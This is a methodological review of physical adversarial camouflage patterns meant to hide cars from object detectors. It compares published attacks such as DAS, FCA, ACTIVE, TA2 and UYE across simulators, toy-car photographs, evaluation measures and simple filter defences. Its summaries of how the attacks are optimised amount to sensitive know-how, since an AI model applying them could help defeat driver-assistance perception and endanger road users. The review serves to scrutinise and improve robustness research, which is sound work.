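They then ran a larger test in Unreal Engine, with distances from 5 to 15 metres and camera angles from level to 45 degrees above the car. The test included a random pattern and an ordinary camouflage print, neither optimised to fool a model.

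| Surface | YOLOv3 | SSD | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain car | 90.7 | 92.2 | 87.8 | 94.3 |
| DAS | 88.5 | 84.3 | 84.3 | 88.5 |
| FCA | 76.9 | 76.4 | 74.1 | 80.3 |
| Random pattern | 70.0 | 79.0 | 74.4 | 69.1 |
| Ordinary camouflage | 60.3 | 59.5 | 58.7 | 67.2 |
| DTA | 33.3 | 47.8 | 47.4 | 49.9 |
| ACTIVE | 19.5 | 33.6 | 41.7 | 45.1 |

Both unoptimised patterns beat DAS on every detector, and the ordinary print also beat FCA on every detector. Reflections fall on the unoptimised patterns too, so they can't be the whole reason. Those patterns probably covered the whole body, as the other repeated patterns in the test did, which would give them an advantage over DAS but not over FCA. A coarse print may lose less of its effect under glare than a texture that depends on exact colours.

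### How much of the car each pattern covers

Suryanto and colleagues left DAS with its usual partial coverage, whereas Wang and colleagues, who designed TA2, restricted every competing full-body attack to the area that TA2 paints, which they describe as the "top and surroundings". Their rationale is that painting an entire vehicle is impractical, but they acknowledge that the restriction affected the results. They suggest that FCA and CAC (Coated Adversarial Camouflage), another full-body attack, did badly because both were designed for fully painted cars. CAC lowered average accuracy by 14 points, compared with 23 for DAS.

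Xie and colleagues gave every method the same full coverage. The table compares the three settings.

| | ACTIVE team's retest | TA2 team's comparison | UYE team's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of DAS | part of the body | part of the body | all visible surfaces |
| Coverage of FCA | whole body | part of the body | all visible surfaces |
| Renderer | Unreal Engine | neural renderer | neural renderer |
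| Measure | AP@0.5 on Faster R-CNN | mean accuracy of six classifiers | AP@0.5 on Faster R-CNN |
| Plain car | 87.8 | 64.2 | 47.9 |
| DAS | 84.3 | 41.5 | 12.0 |
| FCA | 74.1 | 55.2 | 15.1 |

FCA leads in the first setting, where it has more paint than DAS, but DAS leads in the other two, where both have the same amount. On Grounding DINO, full-coverage DAS also cut AP@0.5 from 0.606 to 0.146, while FCA cut it to 0.202.

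Coverage may not explain the whole difference, because the UYE comparison also changed the renderer. It went back to the type DAS was designed for, so DAS no longer had to cope with reflections. The older renderer can't have been enough by itself, since partial-coverage DAS had only a small effect there in the ACTIVE team's test. Full coverage might not have been enough by itself either, since none of these comparisons clearly tested DAS over the whole body in Unreal Engine.

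The pictures also differed. The plain car scores 87.8 on Faster R-CNN in the first column and 47.9 in the last. Xie and colleagues used the DAS picture set, in which the camera always looks down at the car, often steeply. Detectors trained on everyday photographs do worse on such views, and a small disturbance can make them miss the car. UYE's background-matching pattern, which attacks no model, cut Faster R-CNN's score by about half, so some of the 36-point drop with DAS is due to the pictures.

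### The same losses in different hands

The order of DAS and FCA also changes between tests when both have full coverage. In the FCA paper, FCA beat a full-coverage version of DAS by 17 points of P@0.5 on Faster R-CNN and the same picture set. In the UYE comparison, DAS beat FCA by 3 points of AP@0.5. The two measures aren't interchangeable, but that alone is unlikely to turn a 17-point deficit into a lead.

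Differences in implementation are a more likely reason. FCA's designers reimplemented DAS for the larger area, while Xie and colleagues used the official code for both methods. A reimplementation can differ from the original in its loss weights, starting texture or number of optimisation steps, and papers rarely report enough to check all of these.

Changing the task can weaken a method more. TA2's comparison uses classifiers, which don't predict bounding boxes, so only the "car" term of FCA's three-part loss has an obvious equivalent. The version of FCA that did worse than DAS in the TA2 paper therefore probably had a weaker loss, as well as a smaller area to paint.

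These comparisons included some patterns that had not been adapted to the test. In the UYE comparison, the patch method LAP came last of the nine methods on all four detectors, and Co-DETR scored slightly higher on the car with LAP than on the plain car. Xie and colleagues had applied a ready-made LAP pattern to the car. Lian and colleagues list LAP among attacks on person detection, so its poor result on a car is little evidence of how well it works against person detectors.

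### An uncertain source model

A pattern usually works best on the model used to compute it, so the choice of that model can also change a ranking. The DAS designers used YOLOv4 to compute their pattern for attacking detectors. Suryanto and colleagues write that they took the DAS texture from the official code, but also that they followed FCA in generating textures against YOLOv3. It's unclear which model was used to compute the DAS texture they tested.

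The results suggest it wasn't YOLOv3. In the larger test, DAS lowered YOLOv3's score by only 2 points, compared with 8 for SSD, 4 for Faster R-CNN and 6 for Mask R-CNN. The random pattern lowered YOLOv3's score by 21 points, so YOLOv3 isn't unusually resistant to paint.

The same thing happened in a later retest in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), which also presents its own method. The paper treats YOLOv3 as the source model for the attacks, yet DAS had its smallest effect on that model.

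| Detector | Plain car | DAS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 90.2 | 86.8 | 3.4 |
| YOLOX | 95.3 | 88.6 | 6.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.7 | 85.8 | 9.8 |
| Mask R-CNN | 97.7 | 87.5 | 10.2 |
| DETR | 97.6 | 83.9 | 13.7 |
| PVT | 90.4 | 79.6 | 10.7 |

If both teams tested a DAS texture computed on another model, DAS was attacking YOLOv3 as an unseen target while its rivals had full access to it. That difference would partly explain DAS's low rank on YOLOv3, but not its results on the other detectors, where all the rivals in this retest did better.

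### Camera angle, distance and weather

The 2025 retest also shows how much the camera's position affects the results. The team moved the camera around the car in CARLA at eight heights and measured YOLOv3's AP@0.5. The table gives the results for five of the heights and the average over all eight.

| Camera elevation | Plain car | DAS | FCA | DTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97.6 | 93.4 | 93.4 | 76.8 |
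| 15° | 98.2 | 93.4 | 65.8 | 72.4 |
| 30° | 96.2 | 95.6 | 39.8 | 56.9 |
| 45° | 85.4 | 73.5 | 10.5 | 22.1 |
| 60° | 45.3 | 45.3 | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| Average | 90.2 | 86.8 | 52.6 | 54.5 |

At ground level, FCA does no better than DAS. From 45 degrees, it hides the car almost completely, while DAS lowers the score by only 12 points. The team explains that low views show tyres and other unpainted parts, which are strong clues for a detector. A test that uses mostly high views will therefore overstate how well full-body paint works.

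DTA is far ahead of FCA at ground level, but FCA leads at 15, 30 and 45 degrees. Their averages are nearly equal, so a few more street-level pictures would put DTA first. In the ACTIVE team's larger test, DTA led by 44 points on the same detector. Camera angle alone can't explain why the two tests differ so much, because both mixed low and high views. The 2025 team converted every pattern into a texture map for one car, which may have suited FCA, which was designed for such a map, better than DTA, which uses a repeating tile.

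Distance and weather have smaller effects on DAS. At 5 metres, YOLOv3 scored 63.6 on the DAS car and 60.4 on the plain one, so the paint slightly helped the detector. The paint lowered the score by almost 6 points at 15 metres and raised it by about 3 points in fog. A test run only at 5 metres or only in fog would therefore suggest that DAS doesn't work, while a test at 15 metres would show a modest effect.

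FCA is much more sensitive to the light. It scored 52.6 at sunset, 67.0 at noon and 73.6 at night, while the plain car's score varied by only 2 points. The team's comparisons of camera angles and detectors list the same YOLOv3 score as the sunset test, so they appear to use sunset light throughout. FCA would have looked considerably weaker at noon or night.

### Choosing what to count

Even within one paper, a method's rank can depend on the detector. In the UYE comparison, DAS ranked first of nine methods on Faster R-CNN, second on Grounding DINO, third on Co-DETR and seventh on YOLOv8. Testing only on Faster R-CNN and Grounding DINO could make DAS look like one of the best attacks available.

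Xie and colleagues also combine their results into an overall score, half for fooling detectors and half for looking natural. On this score, DAS drops to sixth. They rescale each measure so that the best result in the table becomes 1 and the worst becomes 0:

$$s = \frac{x - x_{worst}}{x_{best} - x_{worst}}$$

Here $x$ is a method's result on one measure. This rescaling makes different measures easy to combine, but each method's score then depends on which others are in the table. Suppose the best detector score is 0.10, the worst is 0.50 and a third method has 0.30. The third method's rescaled score is 0.5. Adding a useless pattern with a detector score of 0.90 raises that to 0.75, even though the method performs the same. The background pattern also gets an overall score of 0.656, higher than any attack except UYE, although it lowers Co-DETR's AP only from 0.596 to 0.540.

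### Testing one's own method

Methods usually rank first in the papers that introduce them. FCA came first in the FCA paper, ACTIVE in the ACTIVE paper and TA2 on most measures in the TA2 paper. When the gradient-calibration team retested ACTIVE on YOLOv3, it came third with an AP@0.5 of 32.2, behind their own method at 2.2 and RAUCA, a 2024 attack whose renderer accounts for weather, at 13.2.

Newer methods may really be better, but researchers can also favor their own method without cheating. They know it well and can adjust it until it works in their test setting, while they often run a rival method once, with its published settings. They also choose the car, the detectors and the camera positions, and naturally pick conditions their method was designed to handle.

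The ACTIVE paper compares camouflage methods on five unfamiliar car models. Suryanto and colleagues had optimised ACTIVE's pattern over five other cars, but they re-optimised CAMOU and DTA on a single Audi. The comparison is reasonable for judging which complete method works best, because being able to use several cars is one of ACTIVE's strengths. It can't show whether ACTIVE's loss or renderer would still give better results if every method had been optimised on the same cars. DAS and FCA weren't included because their textures fit only one car.

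### PADetBench, a benchmark without a new attack to promote

Lian and colleagues built PADetBench to make comparisons less dependent on such choices. It covers 23 physical attacks and 48 detectors, and they ran over 8,000 evaluations. For each attack in the main test, they generated 7,200 images in CARLA, using the same scenes for every pattern. The scenes vary across ten weather conditions, eight directions, five distances and two camera heights.

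For vehicles, the attacks cut detectors' average recall by up to 50 per cent. ACTIVE exceeded a 70 per cent attack success rate on some detectors, while other attacks stayed below 20 per cent. Most attacks were less effective against EfficientNet, RTMDet and the YOLO family. A detector's accuracy on ordinary pictures was also a poor predictor of how well it resisted camouflage.

Other researchers had designed some of the low-scoring patterns to fool depth estimation or aerial detection, and Lian and colleagues deliberately included them to see whether they would transfer. A pattern that makes a car seem farther away than it is won't necessarily hide the car from a detector.

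They prefer recall to average precision because a physical attack is meant to make the detector miss an object, and the share of objects missed is 1 − recall. Average precision also falls when the detector draws false boxes elsewhere, even if it still finds the car. The choice of measure greatly affects their own results.

| Detector | Measure | Plain car | Random noise | ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
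| Faster R-CNN | Average precision | 0.772 | 0.375 | 0.141 |
| Faster R-CNN | Recall | 0.846 | 0.479 | 0.268 |
| YOLOv7 | Average precision | 0.906 | 0.774 | 0.762 |
| YOLOv7 | Recall | 0.962 | 0.924 | 0.931 |
| DAB-DETR | Average precision | 0.838 | 0.391 | 0.194 |
| DAB-DETR | Recall | 0.980 | 0.909 | 0.928 |

On DAB-DETR, a transformer, ACTIVE has a success rate of 77 per cent when measured by average precision and 5 per cent when measured by recall. Random noise is less effective than ACTIVE by average precision but more effective by recall.

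A detector can have high recall but low average precision if it still draws a box around the painted car but gives it low confidence. Suppose the detector draws four boxes on a picture of one car, and only the least confident box is on the car. Recall is 1 because the detector found the only car, but average precision is 1/4 because three false boxes rank above the correct one. Recall measured without a strict confidence threshold therefore underestimates the danger to a system that ignores low-confidence boxes. Lian and colleagues recognise that a single figure can miss a drop in confidence, and they publish both measures, along with versions averaged over stricter thresholds.

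PADetBench's YOLOv7 results also conflict with those in the ACTIVE paper, where ACTIVE cut YOLOv7's AP@0.5 from 92.5 to 41.6 and a random pattern cut it only to 85.7. In PADetBench, ACTIVE barely beats random noise on average precision and does slightly worse on recall. Lian and colleagues attribute such gaps to their harder test conditions. When they removed rain, snow, fog, night scenes and distant cameras, the attacks on YOLOv7 became notably more effective. ACTIVE's original result may therefore hold for clear views at moderate distances but not in the wider range of conditions.

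PADetBench can't settle the argument about attention because its list of attacks doesn't include DAS, TA2 or TPA. Its vehicle attacks include FCA, DTA, ACTIVE and CAMOU, none of which optimises an attention heatmap. The software includes Grad-CAM as a tool for examining the detectors.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A retest meant to find the most dangerous published method should let each one keep its own coverage and renderer, since these are part of the method, and then test all the finished patterns in the same scenes. A retest meant to find out whether attacking attention helps should change only the loss.

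For the second question, researchers could separate the main explanations by testing every combination of three choices: a heatmap loss or an output loss, a pattern on part of the car or all of it, and optimisation with the older renderer or one that includes reflections. For each of the eight combinations, they should compute several patterns from different random starts, keeping the car, source model, smoothing and number of steps the same. They should then test all the patterns in a simulator with the same glossy paint.

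Besides the plain car, retests need a random pattern and an ordinary print as controls at each level of coverage, to show how much any new paint would achieve. Testers should choose each method's settings without using the test detectors, and should let each team check the implementation of its own attack.

Studies should report results separately for each detector, camera height, distance and type of weather before averaging them. They should include average precision and recall at a stated confidence threshold, so that readers can tell whether the detector missed a car or found it with less confidence.

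## Tests with printed patterns and real cameras

A photograph of a printed pattern captures the effects of real light, ink and lenses, which a simulator can only approximate. These photographs take time to collect, so physical tests of camouflage are small, and most use toys or scale models.

| Pattern | Object | Photographs per pattern |
|---|---|---|
| UPC (2019) | two full-size cars | 120 |
| DAS (2021) | toy car | 144 |
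| ACTIVE (2023) | 1:10 model car | 240 |
| TA2 (2024) | toy car | 96 |
| Gradient calibration (2025) | 1:24 model car | not stated |
| UYE (2026) | toy truck | not stated in the main paper |
| Multi-model attack by Liu and colleagues (2026) | 1:18 model car | not stated |
| Image editing by Fang and colleagues (2026) | 180 mm models lit by a projector | 15 in all |

### DAS on a toy car

To test DAS, Wang and colleagues printed each pattern, stuck it on a toy car and photographed it with a phone. They took 144 photographs per pattern, covering every combination of eight directions, three camera angles, two distances and three surroundings. The table converts their percentages into the number of photographs in which each model correctly identified the car.

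| Model | Plain toy | DAS | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 84 | 46 | 51 (UPC) |
| VGG-19 | 58 | 40 | 42 (CAMOU) |
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 43 | 45 (CAMOU) |
| DenseNet | 67 | 49 | 52 (MeshAdv) |
| YOLOv5 | 144 | 133 | 143 (CAMOU) |
| SSD | 130 | 81 | 88 (CAMOU, MeshAdv) |
| Faster R-CNN | 98 | 64 | 75 (UPC) |
| Mask R-CNN | 135 | 79 | 89 (UPC) |

The printed DAS pattern made the toy harder for models to recognise. Inception-V3 recognised the plain toy in 84 photographs and the DAS toy in 46. DAS was the most effective method on all eight models, though on the classifiers it beat the next best by only two to five photographs.

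Results in the simulator did not reliably predict which detectors the printed pattern would fool. YOLOv5 was almost unaffected by the print and still found the car in 92.4 per cent of the photographs, although DAS had lowered its score by about 20 points in the simulator. Wang and colleagues suggest that YOLOv5 does well because its designers built it for real-world use. SSD had lost the least of the four detectors in the simulator, but its score fell by 34 points on the toy car.

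Wang and colleagues didn't photograph an unoptimised print, so their test can't separate the effect of the attack from the effect of covering a toy with any new picture. This matters most for ResNet-152, whose accuracy fell by 12 points with DAS on the toy but had fallen by 18 points in the simulator with a plain smiling face that contained no attack. The four printed patterns also had similar effects on some detectors. For example, Mask R-CNN's correct detections fell from 135 to between 79 and 91 with each pattern.

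### What 144 photographs can settle

Inception-V3 was right about the DAS toy in 46 of 144 photographs, or 32 per cent. If the photographs were independent, the usual 95 per cent margin of error would be

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.32 \times 0.68}{144}} \approx 0.076,$$

or about 8 percentage points, which is 11 photographs. The fall of 38 photographs from the plain toy is far too large to be chance. The gap of five between DAS and UPC isn't. With independent photographs, it would take about 1,400 of each pattern for the margin on the difference to shrink to the size of that gap.

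A paired comparison is sometimes more sensitive. Both patterns appeared under the same conditions, so one could count only those in which Inception-V3 recognised one toy and not the other. The strongest evidence for DAS would be exactly five such conditions, all in its favour. If the two patterns were equally good, each of these conditions would be like a coin toss, and all five would favour the same pattern one time in 16. That is above the usual significance threshold of one in 20, so even this split would not be statistically significant.

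The photographs aren't independent either. They all show one toy with one print of each pattern, in three places. If a sticker was slightly crooked on the bonnet, every picture of the bonnet would include that fault. A third of the photographs were taken from the highest camera angle, 90 degrees, which is presumably straight down. At that angle, the eight "directions" are the same view of the roof, rotated. If the 144 photographs carried only as much information as 36 independent ones, the margin of error would double to about 15 points. DAS would still have a clear effect on Inception-V3, but the ranking of the patterns on the classifiers would be very unreliable.

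A better test would use several prints from different optimisation runs, on several vehicles, and treat each print as one observation. More photographs of the same toy wouldn't solve this problem.

### TA2: 96 photographs and a surveillance camera

The TA2 paper reports 960 photographs of ten surfaces: the plain toy, TA2 and eight rival patterns. Wang and colleagues took only 96 of each surface, from eight directions and three angles in three indoor settings and one outdoor setting. The table gives the number of correct answers for two of the classifiers and the average accuracy over all six.

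| Surface | Inception-V3 | GoogLeNet | Mean accuracy, six classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain toy | 55 | 59 | 58.2% |
| TA2 | 37 | 45 | 33.0% |
| DAS | 38 | 52 | 40.5% |
| TPA | 47 | 51 | 40.6% |
| CAC | 51 | 45 | 41.1% |
| FCA | 46 | 54 | 42.7% |
| MeshAdv | 48 | 53 | 44.1% |
| AdvCam | 48 | 52 | 44.3% |
| UPC | 53 | 54 | 45.8% |
| CAMOU | 51 | 50 | 46.7% |

TA2 matched or beat every rival on all six classifiers, and it beat DAS by an average of 7.5 points. But I would not read much into the individual results.

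Inception-V3 gave 37 correct answers against TA2 and 38 against DAS. But DAS had the higher attack success rate, spoiling 24 of the 55 correct answers, while TA2 spoiled 23. The six classifiers judged the same 96 photographs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six separate tests would give.

DAS led TPA by about 6 points in simulation, but the lead almost disappeared in the physical test. Across all six classifiers, the two patterns differed by one correct answer out of 576.

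The two toy tests also give some idea of how much results vary between sessions. DAS lowered ResNet-152's accuracy by 12 points in the first test and 25 in the second, but lowered Inception-V3's by 26 points and then 18. Both tests came from the same group and presumably used the same DAS pattern. The 13-point change for ResNet-152 is larger than TA2's average lead over DAS.

Wang and colleagues tested the smiling face and an ordinary camouflage print in simulation but not in the physical test, so we can't tell from the photographs how much of TA2's 25-point effect comes from the optimisation.

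They also bought a commercial surveillance camera that photographs and records passing vehicles, and pointed it at the toy from several angles indoors. They show cases in which the camouflage misled the camera's built-in software, whose workings they didn't know, and call this a convincing demonstration of the attack's strength. These cases show that the pattern can sometimes fool a finished product, but they come without a success rate, the number of attempts or a detection rate for the plain toy. If the camera often missed the plain toy too, a few failures on the camouflaged one would be weak evidence that the attack works.

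### UYE on a toy truck

Xie and colleagues fixed printed patterns to a toy truck, placed it on asphalt and photographed it with a phone from several viewpoints. They then ran two detectors on the pictures.

| Surface | YOLOv8 | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Plain truck | 0.739 | 0.922 |
| UYE's base pattern, no attack | 0.898 | 0.864 |
| DAS | 0.715 | 0.619 |
| FCA | 0.775 | 0.731 |
| TPA | 0.741 | 0.877 |
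| DAC | 0.776 | 0.844 |
| UYE | 0.838 | 0.802 |

UYE made the truck easier for YOLOv8 to detect, raising the score from 0.739 to 0.838. In the simulator, the same method had cut YOLOv8's score by more than half. Grounding DINO's score fell from 0.922 to 0.802, but the base pattern accounts for about half of that drop. DAS was the only pattern that lowered YOLOv8's score, though only slightly, and it also lowered Grounding DINO's.

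Xie and colleagues nevertheless conclude that UYE is effective in the real world. They rely partly on heatmaps of the photographs, which they say show that the pattern diverts the models' attention. They made the heatmaps with two models, one of which, DINOv2, they had also used to compute the pattern. If the heatmaps are representative, the pattern on the truck shifted DINOv2's attention, but an unseen detector found the truck more easily.

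The other evidence is their overall score for detection and naturalness, in which UYE comes first with 0.680. GPT-4o rated UYE the most natural, which contributes 0.5 of that score. On the detection half, their formula gives UYE 0.36 out of 1, which is lower than the 0.43 for the truck with no camouflage and the 1 for DAS. UYE therefore ranks first because of its appearance.

The main paper doesn't state how many photographs these figures are based on, so we can't tell whether the rise on YOLOv8 is larger than chance. It refers readers to a supplement for more scenes and measurements. The base pattern raised YOLOv8's score even more than UYE did, which suggests that a pattern fitted to CARLA's streets may have stood out against this asphalt.

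### Rival methods on scale models

The strongest physical result comes from ACTIVE, which doesn't target a heatmap. Suryanto and colleagues 3D-printed two 1:10 models of the same car, left one plain and covered the other with a pattern made using YOLOv3 as the source model. They photographed each car 240 times, at five locations, from eight directions, three distances and two heights.

| Detector | Plain model | ACTIVE |
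|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 90.8 | 8.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 80.8 | 26.3 |
| EfficientDet-D2 | 96.3 | 26.3 |
| YOLOX-L | 96.3 | 40.4 |
| YOLOv7 | 95.0 | 48.8 |

These figures are labeled AP@0.5, but nearly all correspond to whole numbers of photographs out of 240, so they may instead be detection rates. If so, YOLOv7 found the plain car in 228 photographs and the painted one in 117. YOLOv7 was the least affected of the five detectors, and even its drop is several times the margin of error.

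The results also show that the attack weakens when it transfers to other models. The pattern lowered its source model's score by 82 points and the other four models' scores by 46 to 70. Suryanto and colleagues had deliberately printed the texture that worked best on YOLOv3. They didn't photograph a rival pattern or an ordinary print, so the test can't rank ACTIVE against DAS. Comparing results across the two papers can't rank them either, because the toys, places, cameras and most of the detectors differ.

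Liu and colleagues tested their multi-model pattern on a 1:18 factory-made model car. The pattern succeeded 65.7 per cent of the time on the source models, 72.8 per cent on convolutional networks and 70.6 per cent on transformers, about 10 points below the simulated rates. These are good results for unseen models. However, Liu and colleagues again count any confidence below 50 per cent as a success, and they don't report how often the plain car meets that criterion. If a detector's confidence were below 50 per cent in a fifth of the photographs of the plain car, a pattern with no effect would have a success rate of 20 per cent.

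*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* reports tests on photographs of a 1:24 scale model car, but gives the results only as graphs. The attack was weaker than in the simulator, and weakest from low angles, where a driver-assistance camera would usually be. Detection scores fell as the camera moved farther away. The paper attributes this mainly to detectors doing worse at long range, which would also lower the score for a plain car.

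### Light from a projector

Fang and colleagues used no print at all. Their method edits a photograph, so they needed a way to put an edited picture onto a solid object:

1. They projected an ordinary photograph onto blank 3D-printed shapes that matched the scene.
2. They photographed the result, and their software edited the vehicle in that photograph.
3. They projected the edited picture back onto the shapes and photographed it again.

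The detector's confidence hardly changed between the original picture and the first projection, so projection alone didn't hide the vehicle. After the edit, Faster R-CNN missed the vehicle in all 15 test images.

The thresholds help explain this perfect score. Fang and colleagues counted a vehicle as detected only if the confidence was above 0.948 for the aerial scenes or 0.806 for the everyday ones. They chose these values for the best balance of precision and recall on ordinary pictures. Some edited vehicles had confidences of up to about 0.55 in the aerial scenes and 0.71 in the everyday ones, so a threshold of 0.5 would probably have counted a few as detected.

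Fifteen successes out of 15 are also compatible with a true success rate of about 80 per cent, even if the images were independent. The room was nearly dark, the phone stood beside the projector, and the software had computed each edit for that exact view and for the detector under attack. The experiment therefore tests whether the colours survive being projected and photographed. It does not test changing viewpoints, daylight or transfer to other models.

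In a separate digital test of changes in location, Fang and colleagues pasted camouflaged vehicles into five new backgrounds for each type of scene, including rain, fog and winter. Faster R-CNN's AP was 38.2 per cent, compared with 99.5 per cent for the same vehicles without camouflage. This suggests that camouflage matched to a whole type of scene can work in more than one location, but each vehicle kept the same pose and lighting throughout.

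### From a toy to a full-size car

The DAS and TA2 papers both leave tests on a real vehicle to future work. Among the experiments above, only the one for UPC used full-size cars. UPC succeeded in that test against Faster R-CNN, the type of detector it was designed to attack, which confirms that a pattern can work at full size under favourable conditions. The result provides little evidence about transfer and none about patterns that attack a heatmap.

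Scale models could make an attack look stronger or weaker than it would be on a real car. Reflections are one reason to expect that the toys made DAS look stronger. In Unreal Engine, glare on metallic paint hid most of the DAS texture, and printed paper reflects much less than a polished car body. Surroundings could also matter because a paving stone next to a toy is as big as a parking space. A classifier that relies on context may therefore have low confidence even without the camouflage, which may make it easier to push into an error. Inception-V3 recognised the plain toy in only 58 per cent of the DAS photographs, compared with 74 per cent for the plain car in CARLA.

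On the other hand, a small print loses fine detail, and paper creases on tight curves. A full-size version might reproduce the computed colours more accurately. The two kinds of error could partly cancel out, but measuring by how much would require photographs of a full-size car.

### Video, depth and other sensors

All the success rates above come from single pictures, while a driver-assistance system receives video. Suppose a pattern makes a detector miss a car in 70 per cent of frames, roughly the rate Liu and colleagues found on their model. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the car in ten consecutive frames would be only $0.7^{10}$, or about 3 per cent. A tracker that retains a car for a second after each detection would then rarely lose it.

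Real misses wouldn't be independent, because neighbouring frames show almost the same view. A pattern that works from the side but fails from the front could hide a passing car for several seconds, then stop working. The average over viewpoints could be the same if the misses were scattered at random. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to report the longest run of missed frames as a car drives past, which they haven't done for any of these tests.

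A system may also use a second model that doesn't share the detector's weakness. Liu and colleagues provide some evidence on this from the CARLA driving simulator. Their pattern, optimised against two detectors, cut the AP of one, Swin-T, from 94 to 41. For KNet, which labels every pixel, overlap with the true car fell only from 84 to 71, so it still outlined most of the vehicle. The pattern also caused a depth error of 7.9, on the paper's scale, in a model that estimates distance from a single image.

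This protection disappears if the attacker optimises the pattern against both models. When Liu and colleagues did this with Swin-T and the depth model, the depth error rose to 56.7 and Swin-T's AP was 46. They had full access to both models, so the test doesn't show that such a pattern would fool an unfamiliar system.

ACTIVE affected pixel-labelling models without any such planning. In simulated street scenes, MaX-DeepLab correctly labelled 91 per cent of the car's pixels when the car was plain, 78 per cent when it had a random pattern and 17 per cent when it had the ACTIVE pattern. A second camera model is an unreliable safeguard because some patterns fool it.

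Radar and lidar measure distance with radio waves or laser pulses, so a change of colour should affect them much less than it affects a camera. None of the physical tests above included either sensor, or a complete driving system that decides when to brake.

### Filters as a defence

The DAS and TA2 papers suggest that their patterns could help make models more robust, but leave this to future work. Xie and colleagues recommend adversarial training, which adds attacked pictures to a model's training set, and software that detects anomalies, but they test neither defence.

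Fang and colleagues tested two simple filters on their digitally edited COCO pictures. One removes noise by averaging similar patches, and the other smooths colours while preserving edges. The table gives AP in per cent. "Local" edits match the vehicle's immediate surroundings, and "scene" edits match something common in that type of scene.

| Pictures | Faster R-CNN, local | Faster R-CNN, scene | ViTDet, local | ViTDet, scene |
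|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 85.6 | 85.6 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Edited | 15.0 | 16.6 | 19.2 | 12.5 |
| Edited, then denoised | 29.8 | 28.2 | 36.4 | 27.4 |
| Edited, then smoothed | 21.4 | 25.4 | 25.5 | 23.0 |

Denoising restored 17 to 24 per cent of the lost score, and smoothing 9 to 13 per cent. Fang and colleagues explain that their attack changes the vehicle's whole appearance and doesn't depend on fine, fragile detail. The same probably applies to DAS, TA2 and UYE, which all penalise abrupt colour changes and whose patterns have already been printed and photographed.

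The test did not include unedited pictures after filtering, so it is unknown how much the filters reduce accuracy on them. A filter that recovers 15 points on camouflaged vehicles but loses 5 on ordinary ones would lower overall accuracy for a system that almost never encounters camouflage. The attack was also optimised without the filters. An attacker who expected them could include them in the optimisation, so even this modest recovery may overstate the protection.
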